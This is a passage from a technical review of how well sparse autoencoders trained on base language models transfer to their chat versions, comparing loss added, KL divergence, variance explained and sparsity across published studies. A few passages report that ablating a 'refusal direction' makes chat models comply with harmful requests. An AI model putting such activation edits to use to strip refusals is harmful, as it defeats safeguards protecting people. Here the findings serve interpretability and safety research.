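Loss added and KL divergence are not equivalent, although participants in a 2024 forum discussion of SAE tests on GPT-2 small concluded that they are. They argued that training treats the actual next token as having probability 1 and all others 0, and that the KL divergence from this distribution to a model's prediction is −ln of the probability given to the actual token. This is correct, but it describes the divergence between the text and a model, whereas the quantity of interest is the divergence between the unspliced and spliced models. Loss added is the difference between two KL divergences from the text, which does not in general equal the KL divergence between the two models. A participant in another thread made this objection at the time, and the three-token example confirms it, since loss added can be negative and KL divergence can't.

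Whether to use the change in loss or KL depends on what the splice is for. *Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of one attention head in GPT-2 small, uses the change in loss to measure how useful a component is to the model, and KL to measure how much it alters the output, for better or worse. The study also shows how much averaging signed changes in loss can hide. Replacing the head with a simplified account of what it does recovered 82% of the head's net effect on the loss, but 45% by the absolute change in loss, where improvements on some tokens cannot cancel harm on others.

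Some researchers doubt that an SAE should reproduce every detail of the output, since a shift among unlikely tokens may be noise not worth explaining. KL(P‖Q) partly addresses this concern because it weights each token by its original probability. A more serious concern is that KL may not be comparable between models. A strong model may keep most of its common predictions after losing much of its internal structure, so the same KL may reflect more damage in a strong model than in a weak one.

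#### Direction and scale

KL divergence is not symmetric, and papers differ on which distribution comes first. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* gives SAEBench's KL score as 1 − KL(P‖Q) / KL(P‖Z), where Z is the model's distribution under zero ablation. *C²R* (2026) uses KL(Q‖P), with the spliced model first. In the three-token example, the order changes the result only from 0.097 to 0.109. But if the original gives two tokens probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001 and the splice gives them 0.9 and 0.1, KL(P‖Q) is 0.10 and KL(Q‖P) is 0.37. KL(Q‖P) is larger because it heavily penalizes the splice for giving probability to tokens that have almost no probability under the original. Only KL(P‖Q) equals the average loss that splicing adds on text generated by the original model.

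Both scores also use the same weak baseline as loss recovered, zero ablation. *C²R* describes its score as lying between 0 and 1, but the formula can give a negative value if an SAE does more harm than zero ablation, as the transferred Gemma SAE did when measured by loss.

Raw KL values can also be hard to compare across studies. *Breaking the Block* (2025) reports them for SAEs in instruction-tuned models, with a separate table for special tokens. Its training method lowered the KL from about 0.002 to 0.0000018 for an SAE on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The method had the lowest KL in 11 of 12 configurations. The exception was on the 7B model, where an ordinary baseline reached 0.00026 and the method reached 0.00044. The largest of these values is about a hundred times smaller than the tenths of a nat that splices commonly add to the loss, and the smallest is about a hundred thousand times smaller,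 so they were probably averaged differently. For example, PyTorch's KL function by default divides by the vocabulary size as well as the number of tokens. The ranking within such a study can still be sound, but its KL values aren't comparable with another study's loss added.

### When a transferred SAE lowers the loss

The 2024 tests also included splicing the SAEs into the user's half of each conversation, but not into the reply. The results are much stranger than those on rollouts.

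| Target model | SAE | L0 | Clean loss | Spliced loss | Loss added | Zero-ablation loss | Loss recovered | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | native | 95 | 3.25 | 3.17 | −0.08 | 11.63 | 100.9% | 62.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | transferred | 147 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 0.00 | 11.63 | 99.95% | 52.3% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B chat | native | 31 | 4.20 | 6.55 | 2.35 | 15.06 | 78.3% | 67.1% |
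| Qwen1.5 0.5B chat | transferred | 58 | 4.20 | 3.69 | −0.51 | 15.06 | 104% | 55.3% |
| Gemma v1 2B chat | native | 66 | 6.43 | 6.40 | −0.03 | 20.59 | 100.2% | 74.4% |
| Gemma v1 2B chat | transferred | 735 | 6.43 | 46.40 | 39.97 | 20.59 | −182% | −13,574% |

In the Qwen chat model, the SAE transferred from the base model explains 55.3% of the variance and the native SAE explains 67.1%, so the transferred SAE is clearly less accurate at reconstructing activations. Yet the chat model predicts the user's words better with the transferred SAE than with no SAE, and far worse with its native SAE than with no SAE. Taken at face value, the scores of 104% for the transferred SAE and 78.3% for the native one would mean that the transferred SAE is better by 26 points.

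The researchers who ran the tests warned that the losses on user prompts are difficult to interpret, because instruction tuning doesn't train a model to predict the user's tokens. Consistent with this, the unspliced Qwen model has a loss of 4.20 nats, which means it typically gives the user's next token a probability of 0.015. Changing predictions this poor can easily improve them. Splicing can also lower the loss outside chat prompts, as *DLM-Scope* found for diffusion language models.

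One possible explanation, which the tests did not examine, is that the base SAE pulls the chat model back toward the behavior of its base model. The SAE reconstructs activations using directions it learned from the base model, so splicing it in may remove some of what fine-tuning added to the residual stream and give the later layers something closer to a base activation. A base model is trained on all kinds of text, including questions and requests, so it should predict a user's words better than a chat model that has partly lost that ability.

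The Qwen results on ordinary text are consistent with this. Fine-tuning raised the clean loss there from 2.29 to 2.99, and the base SAE added less loss to the chat model than the native SAE did, with fewer active latents. If the explanation is right, loss added makes transferred SAEs look better than they are, because the splice would score better by removing the changes that fine-tuning made. Those changes are often what a researcher is using the SAE to find.

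Other rows of the table fit the hypothesis less well. For Mistral, the native SAE lowered the loss and the transferred one left it unchanged, which is the opposite of what we would expect from a pull toward the base model. The hypothesis also doesn't explain why the native SAE added 2.35 nats to Qwen's loss, which is most of the gap between the two SAEs there. The test used only about 50 short prompts, so a few tokens could move the average.

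A more mundane explanation is that any imperfect reconstruction spreads the model's probability more evenly across tokens, which helps a model that is often confidently wrong. If this raises the probability of the correct token from 0.01 to 0.05, the loss on that token falls by 1.6 nats for reasons unrelated to the base model.

KL divergence could separate the explanations by comparing the spliced model directly with the base model. The test needs three sets of predictions on the same tokens: B from the unspliced base model, C from the unspliced chat model, and S from the chat model with the base SAE spliced in. If the SAE makes the chat model's predictions more like the base model's, KL(B‖S) should be smaller than KL(B‖C).

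Blurring could produce the same result, since a more even distribution is often closer to many others. This can be tested by splicing in a native SAE whose sparsity is adjusted until it disturbs the chat model about as much as the base SAE does, as measured by KL(C‖S). If the native SAE brings the model just as close to B, blurring is enough to explain the lower loss. If only the base SAE does, it is pulling the model's predictions toward B.

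## Choosing the reference, the sparsity level and the test text

The loss that a splice adds depends on the model and the text as well as on the SAE. When He and colleagues moved their SAEs from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to the chat version, one SAE at layer 15 added 0.162 nats in the base model but only 0.090 in the chat model, at the same L0. This doesn't show that the SAE fits the chat model better. The chat model was processing real chat histories, and He and colleagues think predicting such text is less sensitive to errors in the activations. Their two figures can't confirm this, because both the model and the text changed. They also had no native SAE to show what a good score on those chats would be.

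### The grid of tests

For each test, we choose the model that the SAE comes from, the model that runs it, and the text. A base model, its chat version and two kinds of text give eight combinations. The table lists an invented value for the added loss, in nats, for each combination.

| SAE and model | Pretraining text | Chat text |
|---|---|---|
| Base SAE in base model | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Base SAE in chat model | 0.19 | 0.09 |
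| Chat SAE in chat model | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Chat SAE in base model | 0.21 | 0.07 |

A comparison is easy to interpret if only one of the three choices changes.

- Changing only the text: the base SAE adds 0.16 nats in the base model on pretraining text and 0.08 on chat text. Chat text halves the damage before fine-tuning comes into it.
- Changing only the model: on chat text, the base SAE goes from 0.08 in the base model to 0.09 in the chat model. This is the effect of fine-tuning on an SAE that stays the same.
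- Changing only the SAE: in the chat model on chat text, the base SAE adds 0.09 and the chat SAE adds 0.06. The transferred SAE does 50% more damage than the native one.

Comparing 0.16 with 0.09, as in the Llama example, changes two things and makes the transfer look like an improvement.

The last row of the table, the chat SAE in the base model, helps explain the gap between the two SAEs. In the invented numbers, the chat SAE beats the base SAE on chat text even in the base model (0.07 versus 0.08). Its advantage there can't come from matching the model, so it probably comes from the text used to train it. *DLM-Scope* also runs this reverse test on diffusion models, splicing both SAEs into both the base and instruction-tuned models.

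### A worked example: Feature Drift

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) used part of this grid to separate the effect of the text from that of the model. They covered six pairs of base and chat models: Gemma 2 at 2B and 9B parameters, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen2.5 at 3B and 7B. For each base model, they trained SAEs at about 35%, 55% and 75% of the way through the layers. All were TopK SAEs with 65,536 latents and k = 100, each trained on 2 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a large pretraining dataset. The chat text came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contains a million conversations between people and various chatbots.

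They measured FVU for the base SAE in three settings, changing one thing at a time:

1. In the base model on pretraining text.
2. In the base model on chat text. FVU rose by about 5 points.
3. In the chat model on chat text. FVU rose by another 2 to 3 points.

The base SAE therefore lost 7 to 8 points in total, and most of the loss came from the text. Fine-tuning accounted for the smaller part. Galichin and colleagues also trained native SAEs on the chat models' activations, using chat text, and the transferred SAEs were about 9 points worse than these. (The paper writes all of these as percentages. They are most likely percentage points, because a relative increase of 2% would hardly show on its charts.)

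Nine points can be a large difference in error. If a native SAE left 15% of the variance unexplained, a transferred SAE at 24% would have 60% more squared error. Neither the paper nor its appendix reports loss added or KL divergence, so the effect on the chat model's predictions is unknown. It may be smaller than one would expect from the 9 points, because Lieberum and colleagues found a wider gap between base and chat SAEs in FVU than in loss added on Gemma 2 9B.

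The Qwen2.5 models showed almost none of this. Their base SAEs did almost as well in every setting. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's base models having a lot of conversation in their pretraining data, which would make the chat versions less different from them. This could explain why fine-tuning had a small effect, but it explains the small effect of the text less convincingly, because the Qwen SAEs were trained on SlimPajama like all the others. An earlier and smaller Qwen model also shows a text effect of the usual size (see the table in the next section). Another possibility is that a few very large directions dominate the variance in Qwen2.5, which would keep FVU low however badly the SAE reconstructed the rest of the activation. Measuring loss added would help tell these explanations apart.

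### Why a weak native SAE flatters transfer

The transfer gap is the difference between two scores, so a worse native SAE makes the transfer look better. In *Feature Drift*, the native SAEs were trained on 0.5 billion tokens, a quarter as many as the base SAEs. Galichin and colleagues list this as a limitation caused by a lack of compute, and note that the native SAEs still beat the transferred ones. With equal training, the gap would probably have been more than 9 points, though perhaps not much more, since Ghosh and colleagues found that reconstruction-type scores improve slowly after the first few million tokens.

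The training text can also weaken a native SAE. In the 2024 tests of Mistral, Qwen1.5 and the first Gemma, the chat models' own SAEs were trained on the Pile, a large mixture of web pages, books and code, without chat formatting. Lieberum and colleagues also trained their SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B on pretraining documents, although they wrapped each document in the markers that surround a user's message. Both sets of SAEs therefore had little or no real conversation in their training data.

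Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, measured how much this matters. They trained two SAEs on the same layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, one on the Pile and one on LMSYS-Chat-1M. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on 400 million tokens with identical settings and Qwen's chat formatting. They then spliced each SAE into the chat model and tested it on both kinds of text.

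| SAE's training text | Test text | L0 | Loss added | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 0.390 | 81.2% |
| Pile | Chat | 75 | 0.502 | 75.4% |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 0.280 | 80.8% |
| Chat | Pile | 71 | 0.616 | 74.2% |

On chat text, the SAE trained on the Pile added 29% more loss than the SAE trained on chat, even though it used 18 more latents per token. Its variance explained was 5.4 points lower on chat text than on Pile text, about the same as the difference from changing the text in *Feature Drift*.

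Suppose a spliced-in base SAE added 0.52 nats of loss on chat text. That would be 4% more than the native SAE trained on the Pile adds, which looks like near-perfect transfer, but 33% more than the native SAE trained on chat adds.

Comparing the transferred SAE with a native one that has the same training text, token count and settings isolates the effect of the model. Comparing it with the best native SAE available shows how much accuracy a user gives up by not training one. The 2024 tests used a matched reference, so they are good evidence that fine-tuning changed little in Mistral and Qwen1.5, but weaker evidence that a base SAE is as good as anything a user could train for chat. The native SAEs in *Feature Drift* differ from the transferred ones in model, text and token count, so the 9-point difference combines the effects of all three.

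Kissane and colleagues also trained SAEs on the base version of Qwen1.5 0.5B and tested how well each SAE reconstructed the refusal direction, which is the difference between the chat model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing this direction from the activations makes the model stop refusing. A base-model SAE trained on chat text reconstructed the direction more accurately than the chat model's own SAE trained on the Pile, so the choice of training text mattered more than the choice of model for this task. They tested only one small model, with a single SAE for each combination, so the result may not hold for larger models.

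Newer collections provide stronger references. McDougall and colleagues adapted their base SAEs to the Gemma 3 chat models using the chat models' own replies to prompts from two public datasets, LMSYS-Chat-1M and OpenAssistant. A base SAE that looked good against the 2024 type of native SAE may look worse against one of these adapted SAEs.

It also helps to have a reference for a bad score, such as the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues kept close to their random starting values. In one set, the fully trained version explained 80.5% of the variance and the nearly random version explained 69.9%. That gap of about 11 points is not much larger than the 9-point gap in *Feature Drift*, although the models and settings differ. A transfer test could include a nearly random SAE trained in the target model at the same L0. If the transferred SAE scores only slightly higher, that score is poor evidence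 that the source model's directions still matter in the target.

### Matching sparsity

An SAE with more active latents generally adds less loss, so comparing two SAEs with different L0 values is unfair. The transferred and native SAEs in the 2024 tests differed in L0.

The solution is to compare the transferred SAE with a curve of native SAEs at several sparsity levels. Suppose three native SAEs give these results in the target model:

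| L0 | Loss added |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0.40 |
| 80 | 0.28 |
| 160 | 0.20 |

The transferred SAE had an L0 of 80 in its source model. In the target model it adds 0.28 nats, the same as the native SAE with an L0 of 80, so the transfer seems to cost nothing. But its L0 in the target model turns out to be 120. To estimate what a native SAE would do at 120, interpolate between 80 and 160 on a logarithmic scale:

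- The position of 120 between the two is ln(120/80) / ln(160/80) = 0.405 / 0.693 = 0.585.
- The native loss added at that point is 0.28 − 0.585 × (0.28 − 0.20) = 0.233.

At equal sparsity, the transferred SAE adds 0.28 nats of loss and a native one would add about 0.233, so the transfer adds about 0.047 nats, or 20% more. By the same curve, the transferred SAE needs 120 latents to match the loss of a native SAE with 80.

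Correcting for L0 can also widen the gap. In the table from Kissane and colleagues, the SAE trained on the Pile has a higher L0 and a higher loss added on chat text, so the gap at equal L0 must be larger than the 0.112 nats shown.

Lieberum and colleagues present their results as curves like these, and *DLM-Scope* varies the sparsity of both the transferred and the native SAE. The TopK SAEs in *Feature Drift* already match in sparsity, since each uses up to 100 latents on every token, but they give only one point on the curve. The dictionaries should also have the same number of latents, because He and colleagues and Lieberum and colleagues both found that SAEs with larger dictionaries add less loss at the same L0.

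A curve can also show when a gain in sparsity is not an overall improvement. Lieberum and colleagues rescaled the chat model's activations to the typical length of the base model's before passing them to the base SAEs. This lowered the L0 of the individual SAEs, but reconstruction error rose enough that the curve as a whole was very slightly worse.

### What averaging over tokens hides

Fine-tuning has its strongest effects on a small share of tokens, which count for little in an average over a long text. Suppose the first token of a 200-token reply determines whether the model refuses. A native SAE adds 0.20 nats of loss on every token. A transferred SAE adds the same on 199 tokens but 3 nats on the first, which cuts the probability of the correct token to a twentieth of its original value. The transferred SAE's average added loss is (199 × 0.20 + 3) / 200 = 0.214 nats, only 0.014 nats more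 than the native SAE's. This would look like near-perfect transfer, although the splice has probably changed whether the model refuses.

Something like this concentration occurs in real models. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) used a crosscoder, a dictionary trained on the activations of a base model and its chat version together, to find latents specific to the chat model. About 40% of these fired mostly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's message from the reply. The paper also tested keeping the chat model's activations at template tokens and replacing all others with the base model's. The KL divergence from the normal chat model averaged 0.239 over whole replies but 0.507 over the first nine tokens. The calculation left out the first token, where the divergence would have been almost zero because the model predicts that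 token from the last template token.

Galichin and colleagues examined the last template token in Gemma 2 2B. They picked the 64 latents of the base SAE that fired most strongly in the chat model on harmful requests relative to harmless ones. The best combination of these latents had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the true refusal direction. Removing it from the chat model's activations still made the model comply with about 90% of harmful requests, the same as removing the true direction. Adding it to the activations on harmless requests produced refusals only about half the time. The base SAE therefore captured a useful part of the refusal mechanism, but neither result could have been predicted from the average FVU.

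Conversely, an SAE can score better on average but be less useful. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs trained on fine-tuned models had much lower L0 and reconstruction error than SAEs trained on base models. The base-model SAEs were still far better at the study's task, detecting machine-written text.

### Scoring the prompt, the template and the reply

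A chat transcript consists of the user's prompt, template tokens and the reply, and averaging the loss over all three mixes numbers with different meanings. The loss on the prompt can be misleading, since splicing sometimes lowered it in the 2024 tests. Template tokens are the same in every conversation, so their loss is usually uninformative, although their activations can strongly influence the reply. The chat model is meant to predict the reply, so the loss there is the most useful of the three.

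The token positions where the SAE is spliced in can be chosen separately from the positions that are scored. The 2024 rollout tests spliced only at the reply tokens, so the model processed the prompt and template with its own activations and predicted the first reply token without the SAE. The tests would therefore have missed most damage to the model's decision whether to refuse.

A more complete test splices in the SAE at all positions, at the prompt only, at the template only and at the reply only, and scores the reply each time. If the template-only splice causes most of the degradation, the SAE is failing on a few special positions and may still be usable elsewhere. Excluding special tokens from the average, as many studies do, would hide this failure. Reporting the first ten or so reply tokens separately also helps.

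The replies should come from the target model when possible. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains replies from many models, so the target's loss on them partly measures how well it predicts another model's style. Lieberum and colleagues instead had the chat version of Gemma 2 9B write 1,024 replies, sampled at temperature 1, so the increase in loss from splicing also estimates the KL divergence.

The subject and language of the text also matter. Lieberum and colleagues spliced their SAEs into the base models they were trained on and tested them on several parts of the Pile. The added loss was lowest on formulaic mathematics problems and highest on Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings in many languages. They suspect this is because the SAEs were trained on mostly English text. Someone using a base SAE to study a chat model's answers in Finnish should therefore run both the transferred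 and the native SAE on Finnish conversations, since an SAE that scores well on English ones could still add a large loss on Finnish ones.

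## Results reported for base and chat models

The 2024 rollout and user-prompt results came from a larger experiment that began with ordinary text. The researchers trained six SAEs, one on each of three base models and one on each of their chat versions, at the same point near the middle of the network. They then spliced each SAE into both models of its pair to test transfer in both directions. Transfer failed completely for the first-generation Gemma 2B. Later papers cite the results for the other two pairs, Mistral-7B and Qwen1.5 0.5B, when they reuse a base model's SAE.

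### Mistral and Qwen on ordinary text

The Mistral SAEs have about 131,000 latents and read the residual stream as it enters layer 16 of 32. The Qwen SAEs have 32,768 and read it as it enters layer 13 of 24. The researchers trained all of them on the Pile without chat formatting and tested them on 50,000 to 100,000 tokens of the same dataset. They left out outlier activations, which came from less than 1% of tokens.

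| Target model | SAE | L0 | Clean loss | Spliced loss | Loss added | Loss recovered | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | native | 101 | 1.70 | 1.78 | 0.08 | 99.01% | 69.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | transferred | 126 | 1.70 | 1.80 | 0.10 | 98.85% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-7B (base) | native | 95 | 1.51 | 1.63 | 0.12 | 98.71% | 68.1% |
| Mistral-7B (base) | transferred | 72 | 1.51 | 1.79 | 0.28 | 96.82% | 52.6% |
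| Qwen1.5 0.5B chat | native | 27 | 2.99 | 3.42 | 0.43 | 95.75% | 76.1% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B chat | transferred | 18 | 2.99 | 3.23 | 0.24 | 97.64% | 59.2% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B (base) | native | 22 | 2.29 | 2.65 | 0.36 | 96.58% | 74.4% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B (base) | transferred | 44 | 2.29 | 2.67 | 0.38 | 96.47% | 69.9% |

In Mistral-7B-Instruct, the base SAE adds 0.10 nats of loss and the native SAE adds 0.08. Rounding affects the comparison between numbers this small, and loss recovered gives a finer estimate. The gap between the clean and zero-ablation loss is 8.67 nats. The base SAE leaves 1.15% of it unrecovered (0.100 nats) and the native SAE leaves 0.99% (0.086 nats), so the base SAE adds about 16% more loss. Its mean squared error is 26% higher (1,327 against 1,054).

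The base SAE also has 25 more active latents per token, so the gap at equal L0 must be wider than 0.014 nats. How much wider is unclear because the researchers tested only one sparsity level. They also trained only one SAE per model, so we don't know how much the added loss would vary between native SAEs that started from different random weights.

Transfer in the other direction is much worse for Mistral. The chat SAE adds 0.28 nats to the base model, more than twice as much as the base model's own SAE. Sparsity probably explains part of this asymmetry. Both SAEs activate more latents in the chat model than in the base model (126 against 95 for the base SAE, and 101 against 72 for the chat SAE), so transfer to the chat model increases the number of active latents and transfer to the base model reduces it. The counts may be higher in the chat model because its activations have larger norms,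 which would push more latents past their cutoff.

In Qwen, L0 shifts the other way, with both SAEs activating fewer latents in the chat model. The chat SAE seems to transfer almost perfectly to the base model, adding 0.38 nats against 0.36 for the native SAE, but it uses twice as many latents.

The base SAE in the Qwen chat model gives the strangest result in the table. It has fewer active latents than the native SAE and 74% more squared error, yet it adds only 0.24 nats of loss, compared with the native SAE's 0.43. The base SAE is therefore the better tool for studying this chat model if judged by loss, but clearly the worse one if judged by variance explained. As discussed earlier, it may be pulling the chat model back toward its base model.

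### Gemma 2: nearly equal loss, worse reconstruction

Lieberum and colleagues found a milder version of this disagreement in a larger model, Gemma 2 9B, whose chat version has native SAEs at layers 9, 20 and 31. The chat model generated 1,024 replies to prompts sampled at random from the instruction data that Google had used to train Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

On these replies, the native and base SAEs both raised the loss only a little, and the base SAEs raised it slightly more. The difference in FVU was clearly larger, with the base SAEs leaving more of the variance unexplained.

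Lieberum and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning does two things to a model's features:

- It changes the weight of features that the base model already had, for example by making some of them fire more often. The base SAE has latents for these features and can still reconstruct them.
- It adds some features specific to chat. The base SAE has no latents for these, so they end up in its reconstruction error. They have little effect on the prediction of the next token, so losing them barely changes the loss.

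Suppose the chat model's activations have a total variance of 100, of which 5 lies along directions that only the chat model uses. If the native SAE leaves 15 unexplained and the base SAE leaves 20, the base SAE has a third more squared error. But if the later layers hardly use those directions to predict the next token, splicing in either SAE will increase the loss by about the same amount.

The alternative is that the base SAE's extra error does as much harm as the error that any SAE makes. For small errors, KL divergence grows roughly in proportion to the squared error, and on text sampled at temperature 1 the loss added is an estimate of the KL. A third more squared error should then add about a third more loss. The 2024 results allow a rough check, although the researchers did not sample their test texts this way:

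- Mistral on the Pile: 26% more squared error, 16% more loss.
- Qwen on rollouts: 29% more squared error, 18% more loss.
- Mistral on rollouts: 11% more squared error, 11% more loss.

The first two cases fit the hypothesis, since the extra error does less harm than expected for its size. In the third case, the extra error does as much harm as any other error. This case is the closest to the Gemma test, which also used a larger model's own replies. Differences in L0 affect all three comparisons, so they are weak evidence either way.

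A direct test would use a dictionary that includes the chat-specific features, such as a crosscoder trained on both models. The steps are:

1. Find the latents that are active in the chat model and have no counterpart in the base SAE.
2. Add only the contribution of these latents to the base SAE's reconstruction.
3. Splice in the result, then measure both FVU and loss added.

If the hypothesis is right, FVU should fall to about the native SAE's level while the loss stays nearly the same. If the loss falls in proportion to the error, the second half of the hypothesis is wrong.

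Before assuming new features, it would be worth ruling out that fine-tuning only shifted the average activation. One test is to compute the base SAE's average error on one set of replies and add it to every reconstruction on another set. If that closes most of the FVU gap, a constant offset explains most of it.

Even if the hypothesis is right, the new features could matter a lot on a few tokens, which the average loss would hide. Lieberum and colleagues suggest testing on multi-turn conversations and targeted rollouts, which might show such effects.

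They also spliced in the SAEs on the user's prompts, and in some cases the base SAE lowered the loss, as in the 2024 tests. They give the same explanation for this as the earlier researchers.

### Tests without a native SAE

Two other groups compared the loss a base SAE adds in the base model with the loss it adds in the chat model, without training an SAE on the chat model. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, wanted to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Gemma 2 2B. The chat version answered their test questions better, but Gemma Scope has SAEs only for the base version, so they checked whether those SAEs would work in the chat model. On 409,000 tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, splicing in the SAE added 0.863 nats of loss in the base model and 0.886 in the chat model.

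They took the difference of under 3% as evidence that the SAE transfers. But a loss added of 0.86 nats is very high, equivalent to cutting the typical probability of the correct token by more than half. If most of that loss came from a problem that affects both models equally, the small difference would be weak evidence of transfer. For example, if 0.80 nats came from such a problem, the rest would be 0.063 nats in the base model and 0.086 in the chat model, an increase of more than a third.

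The token that marks the beginning of a text may cause problems in both models. Lieberum and colleagues excluded it when they trained the SAEs, so splicing there could do a lot of damage. The paper does not state the layer or token positions of the splice. Reporting the loss with and without the first token would show how much of the 0.86 that token accounts for.

He and colleagues tested far more SAEs, splicing base SAEs into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at all 32 layers, in two dictionary sizes. They ran the model on 4,000 chat histories from WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with chatbots. At every layer except the last, they found no significant increase in the loss added or in L0. The L0 result is informative because their SAEs use fixed thresholds at test time, so a mismatch between the models could have changed the number of active latents.

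The loss result is weaker evidence because both the model and the text changed. Lieberum and colleagues also report that base SAEs reconstruct the Gemma 2 2B chat model's activations well on user prompts, but they did not train a chat SAE for that model.

#### Using the latents in the chat model

Some studies instead test whether a base SAE's latents still have the expected effect in the chat model. In their main experiment, Farrell and colleagues selected latents that fire on hazardous biology text and set each one to a large negative value whenever it fired. Doing this with 10 to 20 latents made the Gemma 2 2B chat model fail a significant share of the biology questions it had reliably answered before.

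They then kept the same latents as triggers but replaced the decoder directions with those of randomly chosen latents. The chat model lost much less of its biology knowledge, and the loss on other text went up. This suggests that the base SAE's directions still have a specific effect in the chat model. In contrast, when they ran the same control in the first-generation Gemma 2B chat model, random directions worked about as well as the real ones, even though the SAE had been trained on that model.

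*Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a less convincing example. It used a latent from a Gemma Scope base SAE to predict when the model's answer to a short programming problem would be wrong. The latent's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.821 in the base model and 0.772 in the chat model. The paper presents this as a mechanism that survives instruction tuning.

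However, a detector that labeled every answer as wrong would score about as well. The base model solved 29.9% of the problems and the chat model 38.4%. If the test set had the same proportions, such a detector would have an F1 of 0.82 in the base model and 0.76 in the chat model. The latent's scores therefore don't show that it detects errors in either model. The study also used a latent to steer the models toward correct code, and the correction rate was 4.0% in the base model and 2.9% in the chat model. Both rates were statistically significant, so steering is better evidence of transfer, though the effect is small.

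### The effect of layer depth

The 2024 tests covered one layer near the middle of each model. *DLM-Scope* compared base and native SAEs at layers 1, 5, 10, 14, 23 and 27 of the instruction-tuned Dream-7B. All were TopK SAEs with about 16,000 latents, trained on 150 million tokens of the Common Pile, a large collection of openly licensed text.

Dream-7B is a diffusion model, so its loss is computed differently. The test hides a random share t of the tokens, scores the model's predictions for only the hidden ones, and divides the total by t so that a text with few hidden tokens counts about as much as one with many. The loss added is the change in this loss when the SAE is spliced in.

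From layer 1 to layer 23, the base and native SAEs gave nearly identical results on this test and on short replies the model generated. Their results diverged at layer 27, the deepest of the six, where the base SAE added much more loss than the native one on the generated replies. Because the two SAEs had identical training settings and ran in the same model, this gap is good evidence that fine-tuning changed the layer 27 activations in ways the base SAE can't represent.

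The near-ties at the other layers are somewhat less informative. The native SAEs were trained on only 150 million tokens, compared with 800 million in the 2024 tests, so they may be a weak reference. The reported variance explained is also uncentred.

Splicing a very sparse SAE into an early layer of Dream-7B can lower the loss. This happens even when the SAE was trained on Dream-7B, so it can't be explained by the SAE pulling the model toward a different one. The same pattern appeared in LLaDA-8B, another diffusion model, but was weak or absent in Qwen2.5-7B, which predicts the next token. Because discarding information can improve the loss in these layers, two SAEs with the same loss don't necessarily preserve the same information.

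The failure at the last layer also appears in Llama. He and colleagues' exception was layer 31, whose output goes straight to the final normalization and the projection into token scores. There are at least two plausible reasons why transfer would break down near the end of a model:

- Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so small changes from fine-tuning in many layers can add up.
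- The last layers prepare the prediction itself, and instruction tuning directly changes which tokens the model should predict.

If only the first reason applied, we would expect the gap to widen steadily with depth. In *DLM-Scope*, the two SAEs instead matched through layer 23 and then diverged. This fits the second reason better, although there are no measurements between layers 23 and 27.

Du and colleagues found a similar concentration near the output when they fine-tuned a model with reinforcement learning. They trained separate SAEs at several depths and measured how much each latent drifted during training. The largest drift of any latent was 0.013 at layers 6 and 13, 0.017 at layer 20, 0.032 at layer 24 and 0.060 at layer 27. This shows that the model's own use of its features changes most in the last few layers, but it isn't a transfer test, because the SAEs had also learned from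 the fine-tuned checkpoints.

In the same study, FVU rose only from 0.521 to 0.539 over a reinforcement-learning run, while the overlap between the latents active at the start and at the end fell to 0.716. The overlap is the number of latents active in both cases divided by the number active in either. Each token has 32 active latents, so if Du and colleagues computed the overlap token by token, about 27 of the 32 stayed the same. FVU can therefore stay nearly the same while the set of active latents changes noticeably. The SAE left more than half the variance unexplained from the beginning, so it may have missed other changes.

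The depth effect is relevant to Kazei, who used an SAE from the base version of Qwen3-1.7B to study the chat version after block 27, the last of its 28 blocks. On 549 items that the model had refused or answered wrongly, the SAE explained only 50% of the variance. It had explained 82% in an earlier check, but Kazei discounts that figure because the check used activations from after block 23, and the SAE is meant for those from after block 27.

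The 50% fits the pattern of poor transfer at the last layer but doesn't prove it, because there is no score for the same SAE in the base model or for a native SAE on the same items. Kazei relies instead on an intervention at the correct point, which flipped the model's behavior in all 30 cases tried. Like Farrell and colleagues' experiment, this shows that the chosen latents affect the chat model, but not that the SAE captures most of what happens at that layer.

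Depth also affects native SAEs. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the SAEs trained by He and colleagues add roughly 0.1 to 0.2 nats at layer 7 and 0.3 to 0.5 at layer 23. A transferred SAE that adds 0.4 nats at a late layer may therefore perform as well as a native one.

### The results side by side

The table lists the loss tests for chat models, including the 2024 rollout results. When a cell has two values, the first is for the transferred SAE.

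| Test | Target model | Layer | Text | Loss added, transferred | Loss added, native | Variance explained | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 tests | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 16 | Pile | 0.10 | 0.08 | 60.9% / 69.2% | 126 / 101 |
| 2024 tests | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 16 | rollouts | 0.33 | 0.30 | 49.7% / 54.4% | 190 / 168 |
| 2024 tests | Qwen1.5 0.5B chat | 13 | Pile | 0.24 | 0.43 | 59.2% / 76.1% | 18 / 27 |
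| 2024 tests | Qwen1.5 0.5B chat | 13 | rollouts | 0.69 | 0.58 | 57.0% / 66.6% | 30 / 43 |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B chat | 9, 20, 31 | rollouts | slightly above native | not given as a number | lower for transferred | several levels |
| Farrell and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B chat | not stated | OpenWebText | 0.886 | not tested | not reported | not stated |
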